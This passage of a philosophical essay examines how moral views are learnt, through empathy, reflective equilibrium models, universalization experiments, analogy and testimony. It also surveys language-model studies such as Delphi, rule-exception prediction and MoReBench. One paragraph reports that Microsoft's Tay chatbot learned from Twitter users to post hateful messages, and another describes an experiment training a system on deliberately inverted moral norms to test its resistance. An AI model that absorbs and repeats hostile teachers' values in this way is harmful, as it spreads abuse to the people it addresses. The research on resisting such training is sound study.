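Railton's best evidence that this kind of learning can overcome other people's judgements is a study of young vegetarians. From about the age of six, some children in meat-eating families refuse to eat meat. They cite animal suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do. Their families treated eating meat as normal, so they could not have got their view by copying their parents.

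### Which errors empathy can correct

The feedback Railton describes best corrects mistaken beliefs about how acts affect people. Suppose a slave owner sells a man's daughter, expecting the man to forget her within a week. If the man is still weeping a month later, the owner learns that he was wrong. The owner will not learn this if he sends the man away too, or if the man has learnt to hide his grief. Railton accepts that people learn from unrepresentative experience, and he thinks much social prejudice arises this way. He concludes from a review of research that the best remedy is for members of different groups to work together towards a common goal and take each other's perspective.

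Taking another perspective can also change a judgement when nothing new has happened. Railton asked students in his ethics classes whether a self-driving car should swerve to avoid killing five pedestrians. When swerving would kill one pedestrian at the side of the road, 82 per cent said yes, but when it would kill the car's passenger, only 38 per cent did. At the next class, about two-thirds said they had imagined themselves inside the car. After they saw this result, 57 per cent said the car should swerve and kill its passenger, and a week later 63 per cent did. These were informal polls of about 35 students, without experimental controls, so they do not establish what caused the change. But the students may have noticed that they were favouring whoever they had imagined being. If so, they corrected one judgement by comparing it with another.

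Now suppose the slave owner predicts the man's grief exactly and sells the man's daughter anyway. The man's reaction doesn't surprise him. He may even feel some of the man's pain but, like a parent whose child cries at a vaccination, find it unpleasant without seeing it as a reason to stop. He is mistaken about whose interests count and how much, and his prediction didn't depend on either.

The owner is wrong by Railton's own criteria, which include that moral thinking is impartial. But the owner would have to accept impartiality before he could learn this from his experience. Railton could reply that all learning needs a starting point. He observes that infants trust their eyes and memory before they have any evidence that these are reliable, and that they couldn't gather evidence without this trust. Concern for other people's pain might be a similar starting point for morality.

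This is a good answer to anyone who demands that moral learning begin from no assumptions, since learning about penguins also begins from some. But a girl who doubts her eyes can check them by touching the penguin or asking a friend what he sees. An owner who doubts that the man's grief matters can confirm only that the man is grieving.

A person's moral beliefs may also affect how strongly he responds to suffering. Railton reports that people's attitudes and their views about who is to blame can influence whether they feel concern for someone in pain or only distress. If the owner thinks the man brought his grief on himself, he may feel less of the concern that might have changed his mind. But Railton also cites brain-imaging evidence that people still feel distress at the pain of those their society stigmatises, so prejudice may not remove the signal completely.

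The young vegetarians show that empathy can change someone's view about whose interests count. But other children in the same families share the same meals, know where meat comes from and still eat it. If one of these children accepts that pigs suffer but thinks this matters very little, watching more pigs will not show whether that child or the vegetarian is right.

Empathy also does little to correct mistaken beliefs about wrongs that nobody feels, such as reading a friend's diary without her ever finding out. Even someone who knows exactly how much each person will suffer cannot use empathy alone to decide how to weigh a large harm to one person against smaller harms to many. Railton does not claim that empathy settles everything. He says that what people learn depends on the quality of their environment, and recommends discussing moral intuitions with others to reduce bias. Discussion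 helps if some of the others have had different experiences, but much less if they all grew up as slave owners.

### When the teachers are wrong

A group at Northwestern University has tested what happens when a learner's teachers are wrong about everything. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn from its users. Within hours it was producing hateful messages, and Microsoft withdrew it the same day. Olson argues that a system that relies only on what people tell it can be right about morality only by luck, because with worse teachers it would have accepted the opposite. He and Kenneth Forbus had acknowledged this problem in their earlier work on teaching norms to machines, *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), where they argued that moral norms need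 more than an empirical basis.

Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, took 109 acts from psychological studies of how people distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They classed 34 as moral, such as hitting someone, and 75 as conventional, such as eating with one's fingers. They then reversed every verdict to create an "Inverted World", in which teachers said people ought to hit each other and eat with their fingers.

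One version of their system adopted whatever moral beliefs its teachers' evidence supported. The other also had five moral axioms that its teachers could not change. Four prohibited harming an agent, restricting freedom, being unfair and hindering access to resources, and the fifth required helping others. Before accepting a verdict, this version checked whether an axiom already covered the act. For example, its general knowledge classed a dog as an agent and kicking an agent as a kind of harm, so it concluded that kicking a dog was wrong, however often its teachers praised the act.

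The table shows how many acts each version judged correctly after learning from the Inverted World. For conventions, "correctly" means in line with that world's customs.

| Type of act | Number | Without axioms | With axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, under a prohibition | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Moral, under the duty to help | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Conventional | 75 | 75 | 74 |

With the axioms, the system rejected most of its teachers' moral errors but still learned their customs. It rejected only one custom, talking back to a teacher, which it had classed as a kind of harm. When Olson and Forbus used the original verdicts instead of the reversed ones, both versions of the system judged all 109 acts correctly.

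The duty to help was less useful because of how the system drew inferences. If all harm is wrong, every kind of harm is wrong. But if people ought to help others, it does not follow that they ought to share their lunch, since they could help in some other way. Someone has to judge when help is needed and what kind to give.

The version without axioms predictably failed completely, since it believed its teachers and they were always wrong about the moral cases. The 28 successes don't show that the axioms are true, because Olson and Forbus chose the label that fitted their axioms where the original studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional. They also added concepts that the axioms needed and the knowledge store lacked. The experiment does show that a learner can resist bad teachers if it has principles they cannot overwrite and enough knowledge to apply them.

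The harder problem is where those principles come from. Olson takes seriously the objection that axioms just give their writers a higher status than the learner's other teachers, but he hopes that very abstract principles will depend less on the outlook of a particular society. However, the more abstract a principle is, the more its effect depends on how the learner applies it. "Do not harm an agent" protects dogs only because the system classes dogs as agents. Slave owners could have given the system the same axiom and a store of knowledge that did not class enslaved people as agents. It would then have been wrong about whose interests count before any teaching began, and it would have approved of beating enslaved people.

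### Where feedback is missing

*A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) separates learning what a population believes from deciding which of its norms to adopt. In the first task, descriptive moral learning, a learner who misjudges people's norms can usually find out from their reactions, so lack of feedback is not a serious obstacle.

In normative moral learning, experience corrects some mistakes better than others. It can correct a belief that an act is harmless, and most everyday cruelty may involve some such belief. It is much less likely to change the mind of someone who knows what her act will do to others and thinks that they do not matter. A relativist such as Harman would say that she is missing nothing. If she is missing something, she may still discover it when her view conflicts with another of her beliefs, such as the belief that nobody should suffer for an accident of birth.

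## Moral inference that does not generalise from examples

A slave owner's daughter may accept slavery and also believe that nobody should suffer for an accident of birth. She can discover that these beliefs conflict just by thinking about both at once, without seeing another case or hearing another verdict. Some philosophers hold that much moral learning works like this, and some writers doubt that a computer could do it. We have to check that doubt separately for each kind of inference, because a procedure that does not generalise from examples may still be an ordinary computation.

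### Making judgements and principles fit

The best-known method of this kind is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named and described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgements, those she makes calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that account for them. When a principle contradicts a judgement, she may give up either, and she continues until her principles and judgements fit together. Her judgements need not be about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's remark that people have considered judgements "at all levels of generality".

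In reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that account for her judgements, which is much like generalising from examples. Unlike someone generalising from examples, she can also revise the judgements to fit a principle. She can keep a principle by deciding that an act she used to think innocent was wrong, whereas someone who has watched a penguin stay on the ground can't keep the rule "birds fly" by deciding that the penguin flew.

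Philosophers long left the details of this method vague. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a computer program. Their model starts with a fixed list of statements and their negations, and a fixed record of which statements imply which. A person's commitments are the statements she accepts, and her theory is a consistent set of statements that serve as principles. The program scores her on three things:

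- *Account* is high when her theory implies what she is committed to and nothing else.
- *Systematicity* is high when a few principles imply many statements.
- *Faithfulness* is high when she has kept the commitments she started with.

Each score is 1 − *x*², where *x* measures how far she falls short. For faithfulness, *x* is the number of initial commitments she has dropped or reversed, divided by the number of statements on the list (leaving out negations). Account works similarly. Each commitment that her theory contradicts or fails to imply counts as 1, and each statement that it implies but she has no view on counts as 0.3. For systematicity, *x* is the number of principles after the first, divided by the number of statements that the theory implies. In the main examples, the overall score is

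0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Suppose the slave owner's daughter starts with three judgements:

- It is wrong to sell a free man's daughter.
- It is not wrong to sell an enslaved man's daughter.
- It is wrong to jail a boy for his father's debts.

She considers two principles. The innocence principle is that it is wrong to sell or jail a child who has done nothing wrong. This contradicts her second judgement. The law principle is that an act is wrong if and only if the law forbids it. The law of her country forbids only the first of these three acts, so this principle contradicts her third judgement. The list has five statements, and the table shows how some of her options score.

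| Where she ends up | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence principle, second judgement reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| Law principle, third judgement reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| Either principle, all three judgements kept | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0.986 |
| The three judgements themselves as her theory | 1 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.912 |

No other combination scores as high as 0.996. The program searches for the theory that best fits her judgements and, because the two principles tie, picks one at random. It then changes her commitments to match, after which no further change improves the score. So the same girl could end up condemning the sale of enslaved children or approving of jailing debtors' sons, and the method gives her no reason to prefer either.

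One more judgement would break the tie. The innocence principle would fit her judgements better if she also thought it wrong to jail a thief's daughter, which the law allows, and the law principle would fit better if she also thought it acceptable to sell an enslaved man's son. So a girl whose parents have taught her many separate verdicts about enslaved people will probably find that the law principle fits best.

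Swapping the weights of account and faithfulness also changes the best option, which is then to keep all three judgements and accept the contradiction. Critics have complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues answer that this depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. They leave open how to choose the weights.

### Whether reflection brings people together

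Alternating between theory and commitments usually works well in small cases. When Beisbart and colleagues ran their program on seven statements from 500 random starting points, 95 per cent of the runs ended with the highest score available. Three-quarters of these reached a full equilibrium, in which the theory implies every commitment and nothing else.

Two people who start from different views may not reach the same equilibrium. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, generated 13,000 random patterns of implication among seven statements and gave the program two starting points for each. Just over half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77 per cent of those led to only one, however the program broke ties. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same in only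 648 of those pairs, about 27 per cent.

Reflection made the simulated people's views more compatible. Two people's views are compatible if they can be combined without contradiction. Among the pairs in which both starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, 7 per cent were compatible at the start and 31 per cent at the end. Part of the rise comes from each simulated person removing her own contradictions, since someone who contradicts herself is not compatible with anybody.

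*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models people who meet cases one at a time. Each person's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance for how much other cases may differ from it. When the rule conflicts with an intuition, the person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, or change the central case or the tolerance. Ten people who started with different rules reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Even those who started with the same rule drifted further apart the more intuitions they had, because each intuition was another chance to change the rule in their own way. They converged well only when they shared a great deal, including the order in which they met the cases.

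In *Reflective equilibrium*, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) report that Baumgaertner and Lassiter have since let their simulated people share verdicts, as real people do, and that groups that communicated more were more likely to settle on one principle. They also describe the philosopher Folke Tersman's proposal that people should not treat a judgement as considered if their peers dispute it. Enslaved people would certainly dispute the daughter's second judgement, but if she regarded them as her peers on moral questions, she would probably have begun to doubt slavery already.

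Agreement would not make them right, since a society of slave owners could agree on the law principle. Richard Brandt complained that the method amounts to "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Rawls partly answers this by allowing only considered judgements, which rules out slave owners' judgements about slavery because they gain from it. Without her second judgement, the daughter would have reached the innocence principle, which implies her other two judgements. To discard it, she has to recognise that her family's gain might bias her, but this is easier than recognising that slavery is wrong.

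Facts can also upset an equilibrium. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels developed, a person tests her principles against background theories as well as judgements. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that the evidence for these theories should be largely independent of the moral views they test. Brun and colleagues describe Manuel Cordes's example of the British rule against trying anyone twice for the same crime. Once DNA tests could show that an acquitted person was guilty, the rule clashed with people's judgements about such cases, and the law changed.

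### Whether reflective equilibrium is a computation

*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) argues that optimisation does not fully constitute reflective equilibrium, because an optimiser looks for the best solution under an already specified formula, whereas reflection revises the principles and judgements themselves. The computer model by Beisbart and colleagues does revise both, but it has no step for generating new principles. If the innocence principle is not on the list, the daughter cannot adopt it, however long the program runs. The objection therefore identifies a gap in this model, but it does not show that a computer could not generate new principles.

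Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, propose dividing the work between people and machines. Their example is a program that matches donated kidneys to patients. Researchers first write down principles from ethics and measure which features ordinary people think should matter. If the resulting program favours patients in better general health, computer testing may show that it disadvantages poor patients, who more often have other illnesses. People still have to decide whether that is unfair. The researchers revise the principles and test the program again until the principles fit people's intuitions.

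The exact method is slow. A person can accept, reject or leave open each statement, so seven statements allow 2,187 sets of commitments. Freivogel mentions a real application of reflective equilibrium with more than a hundred elements, which would allow more than 5 × 10⁴⁷ sets. Nobody can search that many, so people have to revise a few beliefs at a time and may stop before reaching the best fit. Brun and colleagues describe Richard Lohse's version of the model, which works this way.

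### What if everyone did that?

A person can also judge an act without precedent by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people do this. In its main story, twenty people are on holiday by a lake when a new hook appears that catches far more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will, so he would harm no one and break no rule.

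The researchers varied only how many of the others wanted to use the hook. When none were interested, 76 per cent of participants said John could use it. When all were interested but held back out of concern for the fish, only 44 per cent said he could.

The formal model compares everyone's welfare if nobody uses the hook with their welfare if everyone who wants to use it does. It includes only the people who want to use the hook because a test that assumed everyone would act would wrongly count dentistry as immoral. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but few people want to, even though they are free to.

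To test whether participants were merely copying the restraint of the others at the lake, the researchers told a version in which everyone else was interested in the hook but refused to use it out of commitment to traditional fishing. When the hook could wipe out the fish, 51 per cent of participants said that John could use it, compared with 93 per cent when any number of people could use it safely, although the others showed the same restraint in both cases. In another version, John ran a tour boat and would lose nothing if the fish died out. Participants still objected more when many people were interested, so they were considering everyone's welfare and not just John's.

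Most people did not judge the case this way. When Levine and colleagues asked the same people about different numbers of interested fishermen, 55 per cent always approved, 18 per cent always disapproved, and 27 per cent changed their answer. They also excluded many participants for failing questions about the story, including 394 of 1,000 in the first test of the hook. Some of those excluded may have struggled to believe that nobody would copy John.

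Children aged 4 to 11 heard about Jimmy, who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. They were more likely to say this was okay if no other child wanted a stone. But 79 per cent of those who heard both versions gave the same answer to each. The effect was small, but it appeared across the whole age range, whereas Lawrence Kohlberg had claimed that people rarely reason this way without training in moral philosophy.

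These experiments matter for the statistical view of moral learning because nobody in the story had ever blamed anyone for using the hook. Participants who objected worked out a new rule, "don't use the hook", from their understanding of fish and fishermen. But they also needed a way to describe what John was doing. Levine and colleagues point out that the rule to test could be that everybody may use the hook, or that everybody named John may. Asking "what if everyone did that?" therefore helps only someone who can already tell which features of an act matter.

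### Exceptions that follow from a rule's purpose

Similar reasoning can show when to break an old rule. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people whether it was acceptable to jump queues in various places and for various reasons. Participants approved of some queue-jumping but not all of it, so they did not treat the rule as absolute.

Suppose a man buys soup at a deli and comes back for a spoon. Ten people are waiting, and each takes three minutes to serve. If he waits his turn, he will lose half an hour and his soup will go cold. If he goes to the front, he will delay ten people by five seconds each. Suppose also that one customer in twenty forgets a spoon, and that anyone who does may go to the front. This adds an average of 2.5 seconds to a half-hour wait. In return, every customer avoids a one-in-twenty chance of queuing for another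 half an hour, which saves 90 seconds on average. All the customers have reason to agree to this exception before they know who will forget a spoon. They have no reason to let everyone in a hurry go to the front, because then there would be no queue.

People can recognise this exception without having memorised it or seen an example of it. A child who heard only rebukes for broken promises would need about 200 of them to learn that good excuses count. But if she knows that promises let people rely on each other, she can work out that her friend would rather eat alone than have her leave a cyclist bleeding by the road. A driver who finds no engine under the bonnet knows in much the same way that her car won't start. So a modest understanding of why promises matter can let a person work out when to break one, at least in cases like this. This account fits Lance and Little's idea that a principle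 can lose its point.

The queue experiments are weaker evidence for this than the story about the hook, because most people have seen someone go to the front for a spoon or a napkin and may just remember that others did not mind. The purpose of a rule may also be unclear, whereas people seldom disagree about what an engine is for. Suppose a man secretly promises his dying father that he will never sell the family farm. If promises exist to let people make plans, this one stops mattering when his father dies, but if they exist to respect people's wishes, it may bind him for life.

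Working out what everyone would agree to is harder when people's interests differ. *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine et al., 2025) addresses this difficulty. Contractualism is the view that right and wrong depend on what people could agree to under suitable conditions. The paper proposes that AI systems approximate such agreements with shortcuts that save effort but lose some accuracy. A person at the deli could do the same. On most days she can follow the rule about queues. If someone wants to skip the queue for a spoon, she can ask what would happen if everyone did that. If two people both claim an emergency, she may have to imagine how they would settle it, or ask them. She also needs a way to tell which method to use in each case.

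None of these methods determines whose agreement counts. Slave owners could agree among themselves on rules that suit them all. Even if an enslaved man took part, he might accept almost any terms to avoid being separated from his daughter. Rawls tried to avoid both problems by imagining that people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Someone who accepts that condition can calculate what follows from it, but the calculation gives a slave owner no reason to accept the condition.

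### Analogies and new moral concepts

In the mid-1970s, Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a senior scientist kept making sexual advances and touching her. When she claimed unemployment benefit and an official asked why she had left, she had no ready name for what had happened and gave "personal" reasons. Her claim failed. In 1975, she and other women who were preparing a public meeting about such experiences wanted a term for the whole range of behaviour, and settled on "sexual harassment". The philosopher Miranda Fricker made the episode well known in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007).

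Many people had regarded sexual harassment at work as flirting or a private matter. American courts already accepted that racial abuse at work could be discrimination, and in 1982 a federal appeals court reasoned by analogy that a woman who has to put up with sexual abuse to earn a living faces a barrier to equality, just as a worker who has to put up with racial abuse does. In 1986 the Supreme Court accepted that such harassment was unlawful discrimination. People could now recognise acts they had known about for years as wrong, and as part of a pattern of wrongs.

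A learner who only adjusts weights on a fixed list of features could not have made this change, because the list did not include the relevant feature. A child trying to learn which birds fly without the concept of a penguin would have the same problem.

Drawing an analogy can still be a computation. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that people pair the items in one case with those in another so that the relations among the items match. Here, the racist colleague corresponds to the harasser, and in each case a worker has to endure abuse to keep her job. Two cases with ten items each allow 3,628,800 complete pairings. Finding the best match is NP-hard in general, but computer programs find good matches quickly by combining smaller ones.

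Someone has to describe the cases before these programs can compare them. If the description of Wood's case includes only a man's attraction to a colleague, nothing in it matches racial abuse, and a clumsy courtship looks like a better comparison. The women at the meeting supplied the missing relations by telling each other what had happened to them and how it had affected them. An analogy alone also doesn't show which comparison is right, so people still have to test the comparison against their other judgements.

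New concepts also change common-sense beliefs. The concept of a germ explained why a doctor's unwashed hands could kill his patients. But the effect of handwashing could be measured without that concept. In Vienna in the 1840s, before doctors accepted that germs cause disease, Ignaz Semmelweis counted how many patients died with and without it. The women also had evidence of what harassment had done to them, but counting its effects could not by itself show that it was wrong.

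### Understanding why an act is wrong

Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that a person can know that an act is wrong without understanding why, and that nobody can give her that understanding just by telling her the answer. In Hills's example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know this, if the friend is reliable and right.

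To understand why eating meat is wrong, Eleanor would have to follow an explanation and give it in her own words. She would also have to draw the conclusion from the reasons for it, and do the same in similar cases where the reasons differ slightly. If the reason is that farm animals suffer, for instance, she should be able to work out what follows for eggs, or for a deer that died in an accident. Predicting her friend's verdicts perfectly would not be enough, because she would be inferring them from facts about her friend, not from the suffering of animals.

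Hills thinks this matters because a good person acts for the right reasons and can justify herself to others. Karen Jones had earlier defended relying on other people's moral judgement. She describes Peter, who lives in a shared house and is bad at recognising sexism in people who apply to join. He does better to trust the judgement of the women he lives with than his own. Paulina Sliwa argues that asking for moral advice can be a sign that someone cares about doing the right thing. Both points seem correct, but neither shows that Peter understands what the women have noticed. Hills can agree that he should listen to them and still think he has more to learn.

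Testimony that includes reasons can also help someone towards understanding. The women can tell Peter why a remark was sexist, and after enough explanations he may start to notice such remarks himself. This takes practice, as learning to drive does, but that is no reason to think moral understanding is beyond computation. Hills describes moral understanding mostly as a set of abilities, such as explaining a verdict and extending it to new cases, and we could test whether a person or a machine has them. If understanding also requires caring about the people affected, inference alone does not guarantee it in humans or machines.

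People apply a different standard to common-sense beliefs, and generally don't think less of someone for taking it on trust that penguins can't fly. If Hills is right, moral learning is harder in that success requires more than correct verdicts. But inferring a verdict from its reasons may take no more computation than inferring that a car without an engine will not start.

### What each form of inference costs and assumes

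| Form of inference | Time | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective equilibrium | Exponential if the person checks every combination, much less if she revises a few beliefs at a time | Starting judgements, candidate principles, what implies what, and the weights |
| "What if everyone did that?" | One comparison, once she has predicted the effects | A description of the act, who wants to do it, and whose welfare counts |
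| Agreement | Little when people's interests are alike, but it can grow very quickly with the number of people when they differ | Who takes part, on what terms, and what they want |
| Analogy | NP-hard for the best match, but fast for a good one | Descriptions that include the relevant relations |
| Understanding why | Long practice, then often little for each new case | Correct reasons to learn from |

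Much of what these forms of inference take as given has an everyday counterpart. A mechanic working out why a car won't start also needs a list of possible faults and a description that mentions the right symptoms. But someone working out what people could agree to must first decide whose interests count, which the mechanic does not have to do. If they leave out enslaved people at the start, more computing time will not correct the omission.

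## What trained language models show

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. Developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Nobody gives it a list of defaults about birds or promises, yet a current model will answer that penguins don't fly and that a woman may miss a lunch she promised to attend if she stops to help an injured cyclist. We can therefore use these models to test some claims about what can be learnt from examples.

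### Early systems, 2021 to 2023

Delphi was an early large-scale attempt to teach a language model moral judgement. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described it in a 2021 preprint and then in a January 2025 journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. Delphi reads a description such as "killing a bear" and returns a verdict such as "it's wrong". The researchers built it on a model that already answered common-sense questions, because moral verdicts often depend on ordinary facts. For example, someone must know that a live wire can kill to judge whether it is all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin. They then trained the model on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from white, educated Americans.

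Delphi's verdicts matched those of human judges on 92.8 per cent of cases outside its training data. GPT-4, a general-purpose model without Delphi's training, matched them on 79.5 per cent. Part of that gap may come from Delphi's exposure to the sort of answers the judges tended to give, since the older GPT-3 rose from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included some examples.

Delphi needed few moral examples. With roughly 1,700 judgements, a thousandth of the training set, it reached 86.9 per cent accuracy. The full set raised this to 93.2 per cent, which only about halved its errors. Its earlier training on text and common-sense questions had presumably supplied much of what it needed, although many verdicts may require little more than recognising a word like "stealing".

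Exceptions are a better test, because the same word appears in cases with opposite verdicts. Delphi judges that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is okay, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple acts in this way. Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5 per cent of cases by the right amount. Training on a set that included detailed cases such as "speaking loudly in a library" produced better results than training on a set seven times larger that contained only bare acts such as "speaking".

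Delphi also made mistakes that people rarely make, especially on unusual questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. It described eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find this offensive. When Jiang and colleagues tested it on about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", it disagreed with 1.3 per cent, most often those about poor or homeless people. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" reduced this to 0.2 per cent. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learnt people's aspirations as well as their prejudices.

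A hybrid version combines Delphi with explicit rules. It divides a description into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good", and collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole. It adds verdicts from ten general principles, including one against killing, and then looks for the combination of verdicts with the least conflict. This resembles reflective equilibrium on a very small scale. This kind of search is NP-hard in general, but each case involves so few verdicts that a computer can finish it quickly.

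*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could predict when people would accept breaking a rule. It used 148 short stories from studies of human rule-breaking. The stories involve jumping a queue, interfering with a neighbour's property, and breaking a rule invented for a summer camp that forbids children to "cannonball" into the pool. Nobody could have learnt the exceptions to the camp's rule from past cases. In one story, the camp made the rule so that noise would not distract children in the art tent, and a girl wants to jump in because a bee is attacking her. About 70 per cent of people said she could. In another, the rule was meant to keep splashes off the art, and the child who wants to jump is too small to make much noise but still makes a big splash. In that case, 32 per cent said the child could jump.

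Jin and colleagues got better predictions by making a model answer questions before giving its verdict. It had to state whether the act broke a rule, what the rule was for, who would gain or lose and by how much, and whether the benefits outweighed the costs. This method beat the best of seven existing models by 6.2 per cent on a score that balances missed exceptions against false ones. The improvement fits the view that people can work out exceptions from a rule's purpose. But the researchers supplied the questions, so the model did not have to discover that purpose matters.

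A system can also look for defeaters that a description leaves out. ClarifyDelphi (Pyatkin and colleagues, 2023) asks clarifying questions about social and moral situations, and its training rewarded questions whose answers could overturn a verdict. If we knew only that a man broke a promise, a good question would be why, since he might have stopped to save a child.

### What a model learns by predicting verdicts

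Predicting how people will judge an act is a different problem from deriving a judgement from principles. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define the first as estimating

P(*j* | *q*, π)

which is the probability that a member of the population π would give the judgement *j* on the question *q*. In the second, the system must identify the relevant features of the case and derive a judgement from them using the principles of a particular moral theory. A model could predict opinion perfectly without producing a valid argument. It could also argue validly from a theory to a conclusion that most people reject.

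Delphi and the stories about rule-breaking test prediction, which is descriptive moral learning. Deriving a judgement from a moral theory is closer to normative moral learning, but it differs because the theory may be mistaken. For example, where the law allows the sale, a slave owner who believes that an act is wrong if and only if the law forbids it can validly derive that selling an enslaved man's daughter is permissible.

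Delphi's results make the strongest claims that descriptive learning is intractable hard to maintain. Delphi learned to predict most everyday verdicts in a feasible amount of time, even if finding the best possible predictor would take far longer. We should expect this if people's verdicts are much more orderly than the arbitrary data in the proofs of intractability.

Delphi also supports the claim that people's moral verdicts follow a pattern. The program contains about 11 billion adjustable numbers, so a finite description produces over 90% of the verdicts. Particularists can again reply that a pattern with such a long description is not a principle, and that the remaining cases may be the ones where no code can capture moral judgement. Delphi's score cannot settle this, because it does not separate errors that may come from inconsistent judges or missing knowledge from errors that may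 come from cases that follow no rule.

The results are less damaging to Mikhail's view that children are born with a moral grammar. They show that a learner can pick up moral distinctions from text without such a grammar, but the learner had much more text than any child. A child who heard ten moral judgements a day would need over 460 years to hear 1.7 million. She could hear 1,700 in under six months, but Delphi had already been trained on a vast amount of text before it was given its first 1,700. Mikhail can still argue that the evidence children get is too limited for them to learn these distinctions without an innate grammar.

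### Finding what matters in a story

Most test cases for moral judgement, such as "killing a bear to save a child", include only the relevant facts. A person at the scene has to notice those facts among many others, which is a form of the relevance problem. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could pick out the relevant facts.

In the first experiment, six models and a group of people without philosophical training answered questions about 12 stories from published collections. They had to list the morally relevant features, give each a weight, explain why it mattered, reach a conclusion, and identify any further information that would help. Another 590 people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each task. No model's answers did significantly worse than the human answers on any task, and most models' answers did better on some.

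The second experiment used 12 new stories from an unpublished collection. The researchers had a model remove morally loaded words and mix the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Several models now did worse than people at picking out the relevant features. The table shows Kilov and colleagues' statistical estimates of how often an assessor would prefer the language model's list of features to the human one. "Even" means there was no significant difference.

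| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | Even |
| o1 | 56% | Even |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Even | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | Even | Even |

Kilov and colleagues call the change a striking reversal, but the differences are modest. Even the worst model's list would be preferred about two times in five. The human answers were also unusually good, because the researchers chose the best of several for each story. The stories in the two experiments differed in other ways too, so the irrelevant details may not explain the whole change. To isolate their effect, researchers would have to test the same story with and without them.

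Professional philosophers also answered the new stories, and their answers did no better than other people's on any task. Perhaps training in philosophy does not improve this sort of judgement, or the assessors could not recognise a better analysis. If they could not, the assessors' preferences are also weak evidence about the models.

The models in the experiment date from 2024 and early 2025. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) tested newer ones and reached a more favourable conclusion. Seth Lazar is an author of both papers, but the later one re-examines a different study, MoReBench (Chiu et al., 2025). For MoReBench, philosophers listed points that a good analysis of each dilemma should make. Models then wrote free-form analyses, and an automated judge checked these against the lists. Even leading models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent.

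Zhu and Lazar argue that this comparison was unfair, because the philosophers wrote lists while the models wrote essays. An essay may pursue one line of argument and leave out points its author knows. When three leading models wrote lists for 100 of the dilemmas, they included 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. Four much smaller models included 81 to 86 per cent, although their essays had scored under 60 per cent.

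The models also made points that the philosophers had not. To count these, Zhu and Lazar took another 100 dilemmas, choosing those where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own, and compared the philosophers' lists with lists from 11 models. Each comparison had, on average, about five points that only the model made and two that only the philosopher made, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. But about four-fifths of the models' lead came from points about how to conduct the analysis, such as presenting both sides fairly, suggesting practical steps or admitting uncertainty. The philosophers had slightly more points of their own about consequences, harm and benefit, 917 to the models' 878. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' extra points may not count as moral considerations.

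They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' points were narrower than MoReBench's own instructions allowed. After they had two models rewrite those points in more general terms, the average score for the original essays rose from 71 to 89 per cent. This shows that the wording of the lists had lowered the scores, but the rewriting also made the test less informative. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the comparison, scored 89 per cent on the rewritten lists, almost the same as models many times its size. Either small models are nearly as good at moral analysis as large ones, or the test has become too easy to measure the difference.

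The two papers are compatible, because a model may identify the kinds of fact that matter morally in a tidy dilemma but still overlook one in a cluttered story. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge this and limit their claim to structured dilemmas. They also cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

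These results support part of Horgan and Timmons's claim about the relevance problem. The models often find the relevant facts without a list of exceptionless principles, so such a list is not necessary for finding them.

### How models combine good and bad acts

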